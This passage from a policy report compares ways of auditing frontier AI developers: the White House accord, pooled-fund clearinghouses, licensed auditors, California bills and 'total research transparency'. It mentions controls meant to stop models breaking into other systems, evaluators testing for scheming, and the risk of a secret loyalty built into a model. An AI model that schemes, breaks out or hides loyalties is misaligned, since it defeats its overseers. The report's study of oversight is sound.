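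1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and are also meant to keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
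4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no new legal duties. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), its text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law "over time", and Trump called the accord "morally binding". NPR adds that companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

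A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the work. It had formally adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), and it told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The accord originally had no deadlines, but in early December the six companies agreed to some (listed in Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it aims to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

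The bigger gap is that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A company could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks. Desai's own firm sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter requirements, but the criticism is correct. OpenAI has presented its pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, so a company could apparently comply with access as narrow as the access Apollo complained about. The signatories could close much of the gap by adopting an existing standard such as AEF-1.

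They may also disagree about what independence means, because people worry about more than commercial ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have long been concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Such ties could influence which risks an evaluator looks for, but they don't give it a reason to please the company it evaluates, which is the main danger when that company is also its customer.

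### What happens when the company pays

Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million a year from assessing one developer and hopes to keep the contract for another five years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 50%, it costs the evaluator an expected $2 million (0.4 × $5 million). The evaluator therefore has a reason to write a favourable report even if the developer never asks for one. If a third party assigned evaluators at random and paid them from a common fund, a harsh report would not reduce the evaluator's income.

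The best evidence that this matters comes from pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to have a private auditor measure their pollution each year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants, about half of which they picked at random for a new system:

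1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers measured some of the same pollution again, without warning the auditor.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limits. The plants also reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to see the true figures. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors.

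The experiment is strong evidence against letting companies choose and pay their own auditors, but it tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment or pooled payment would achieve without the repeat measurements. This is a problem for AI because repeat measurements are harder. An engineer can put another probe in a chimney, but a second evaluator of an AI model would need the same checkpoint and access, and might get a different answer just by wording the prompts differently.

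There are also far fewer evaluators to choose from. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. If only three can test for scheming, assigning one at random will often give a developer the evaluator it would have picked anyway. Random assignment would still improve the evaluator's incentives, because a gentle report would no longer help it win the next job.

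### A clearinghouse for evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system for AI that resembles the one in Gujarat. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse between the developers and the private firms that audit them. It would work in three steps:

1. **Accreditation.** The clearinghouse sets minimum standards for auditors and admits the firms that meet them, with direct government oversight of those firms. The model is financial auditing, in which US public companies use auditors accredited by an independent board.
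2. **Pooled funding.** Companies that opt in pay a fee that finances the accredited auditors. The proposal also aims to make funding stable enough for new auditing firms to enter the market.
3. **Assignment.** When a model needs an audit, the clearinghouse assigns an auditor, so the developer can't look for a lenient one.

Suppose six accredited firms can assess biological risks and two of them have recently worked for the developer. The clearinghouse could exclude those two and choose among the other four. The developer would pay for the audit without knowing which firm would do it.

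The proposal's main weakness is that participation is voluntary. The Foundation Model Transparency Index also relied on companies' cooperation, and by 2025 most of them would not write reports for it. Companies with the most to hide would be the most likely to stay out. Congress could reduce this problem, for example by making participation a condition of selling AI to the government.

Political pressure is another risk. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. It therefore wants private auditors to do the testing and the government to oversee them. But an administration that controlled accreditation could still exclude auditors it disliked. The attacks on evaluators with ties to effective altruism make this a realistic worry.

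Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent non-profit run the pool instead, with advice from industry and civil society. This could ease competition-law concerns about rivals pooling their money. To qualify, assessors would need strong security and experience of attacking models to find their flaws. An existing fund for AI safety research began with a similar structure. A non-profit would be better protected from a hostile administration than a federal body, but it could not force developers to take part.

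### Licensed private auditors

Another group of proposals would have the government license private bodies to check developers, but developers would still choose which one to use. Supporters call these bodies independent verification organisations. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) includes the idea among its state, federal and industry proposals.

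California has considered outside audits several times:

| Bill | What it proposed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Yearly independent audits of developers of the largest models | The legislature passed it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53 (2025) | Independent audits of large frontier developers from 2030 | Legislators dropped the audits, and the rest became law |
| SB 813 (2025) | State-approved private bodies that certify AI models | It did not pass in 2025 |

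SB 813 is the closest of these to a licensing system. As introduced, it would have encouraged developers to seek certification by giving certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries their models caused. SB 1047 would have made audits compulsory, but Newsom's main objection was to how the bill selected the models it covered, so his veto is weak evidence about whether audits are a good idea. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

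Competition between licensed bodies is one such pitfall, because the body with the easiest standards may attract the most customers if developers can choose. Legal protection makes this worse, because a developer would get the same protection from an easy certificate as from a demanding one, while an injured person would find it harder to win compensation. The state could withdraw a lenient body's licence, but it would first have to notice the problem, and New York City's record with hiring audits gives reason to doubt that it would.

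Even some developers seem to accept that they shouldn't be free to pick whichever evaluator suits them. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, published by Fathom, which campaigns for this kind of system, reports that Anthropic has called for licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for evaluators. Licensing combined with neutral assignment of evaluators would be much closer to the clearinghouse than to SB 813.

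### Harms that nobody is assigned to study

Even a well-paid, independent evaluator can study the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed evaluation system could neglect the harms that affect people most, miss the most important ways in which risks arise, or protect AI companies more than people. It cites New York City's hiring law, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

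The newer arrangements are also narrow, but in the risks or models they cover. The accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. The Frontier Model Forum's report is about severe harms from frontier models, and the EU's plan for scoring evaluators covers only models with systemic risk. Neither these arrangements nor OpenAI's pilots would provide an evaluator to check a small lender's credit model for bias.

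Research on catastrophic risks gets priority for a good reason, since one failure could kill many people, but also because the people who design the arrangements work on those risks. A pooled fund could reserve part of its money for questions that affected communities choose. If it raised $50 million a year and reserved a tenth, that would pay for 20 studies a year at $250,000 each. The communities would need a vote on how to spend the money, not just consultation, because Amsterdam's welfare recipients were consulted and then ignored. Access would still be a problem, since a fund for frontier models could not make a small lender open its systems to researchers.

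### Total research transparency

The most far-reaching proposal would remove most of the need for appointed evaluators. *Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends that the United States and China regulate frontier AI jointly, so that each can take time over safety without fearing that the other will race ahead. Its central mechanism is "total research transparency", which roughly means that everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run any experiment a researcher could run. If one country disliked what the other was doing, they would discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it. The model weights would remain secure, even from the researchers, and customers' data would stay private.

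In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) assesses the idea from experience at METR, having helped run the project behind its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR had to show in advance that each question was clearly connected to the risk of misaligned models. It couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail, so it was unlikely to discover problems it hadn't already thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. Because the companies could also redact what they had shared, for several months only a few people at METR could discuss all of it. When more people joined the discussion, they raised many new considerations.

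Cotra argues that full openness would make it easier to work out good rules and enforce them. Outsiders wouldn't have to guess in advance which facts would matter, and they could check directly whether a company was following a rule. So could staff at competing companies, who have the expertise and a strong motive to report violations. A company would also find it much harder to build a secret loyalty to itself into a model that governments or armies rely on.

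Cotra also calls the proposal "a very tall order". Companies would lose most of the value of their research secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The politics look just as difficult. In September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but NPR quotes Trump explaining why he wanted to do no more: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." The plan also carries a security risk because anyone with enough chips could copy the published methods, so it would work only if the two governments could control who had those chips.

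Cotra expects a system more limited than total transparency, based on third-party auditing, and thinks it can achieve a lot, especially with more embedded evaluators. But Cotra also thinks anything less than total transparency would make it harder to know whether powerful AI systems deserve trust. This seems right about frontier developers, but it's less clear that someone refused a loan would benefit, since publishing the lender's training code would not reveal its refusal rates if the customer data stayed private.

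### How the arrangements compare

| | Who chooses what to study? | Who pays? | Who gets access? | Who decides what to publish? | Who can enforce the terms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's approach | Developer, sometimes with the assessor | Usually the developer | Assessors the developer engages | Depends on the contract | Only the parties to the contract |
| International network | Member institutes, for shared methods | Mainly member governments | Nobody, since it only gives guidance | Each evaluator | Nobody |
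| EU plan for evaluators | Developer, within the law and the code | Usually the developer | Qualified evaluators the developer engages | Mainly the developer, which also reports to the AI Office | European Commission |
| White House accord | Company and its auditor | Company | Auditor the company hires | Reports go to a committee of the company's board | Nobody outside the company |
| Clearinghouse (proposed) | Auditor, under common standards | Companies that opt in | Accredited auditor the clearinghouse assigns | Depends on the standards | Clearinghouse, but only over those that take part |
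| Licensed auditors (proposed) | Auditor, under the terms of its licence | Usually the developer | Licensed auditor the developer chooses | Depends on the licence | Government, by withdrawing the licence |
| Total research transparency (proposed) | Any researcher | Whoever runs the study | Everyone, except to weights and customer data | Whoever runs the study | US and Chinese governments |
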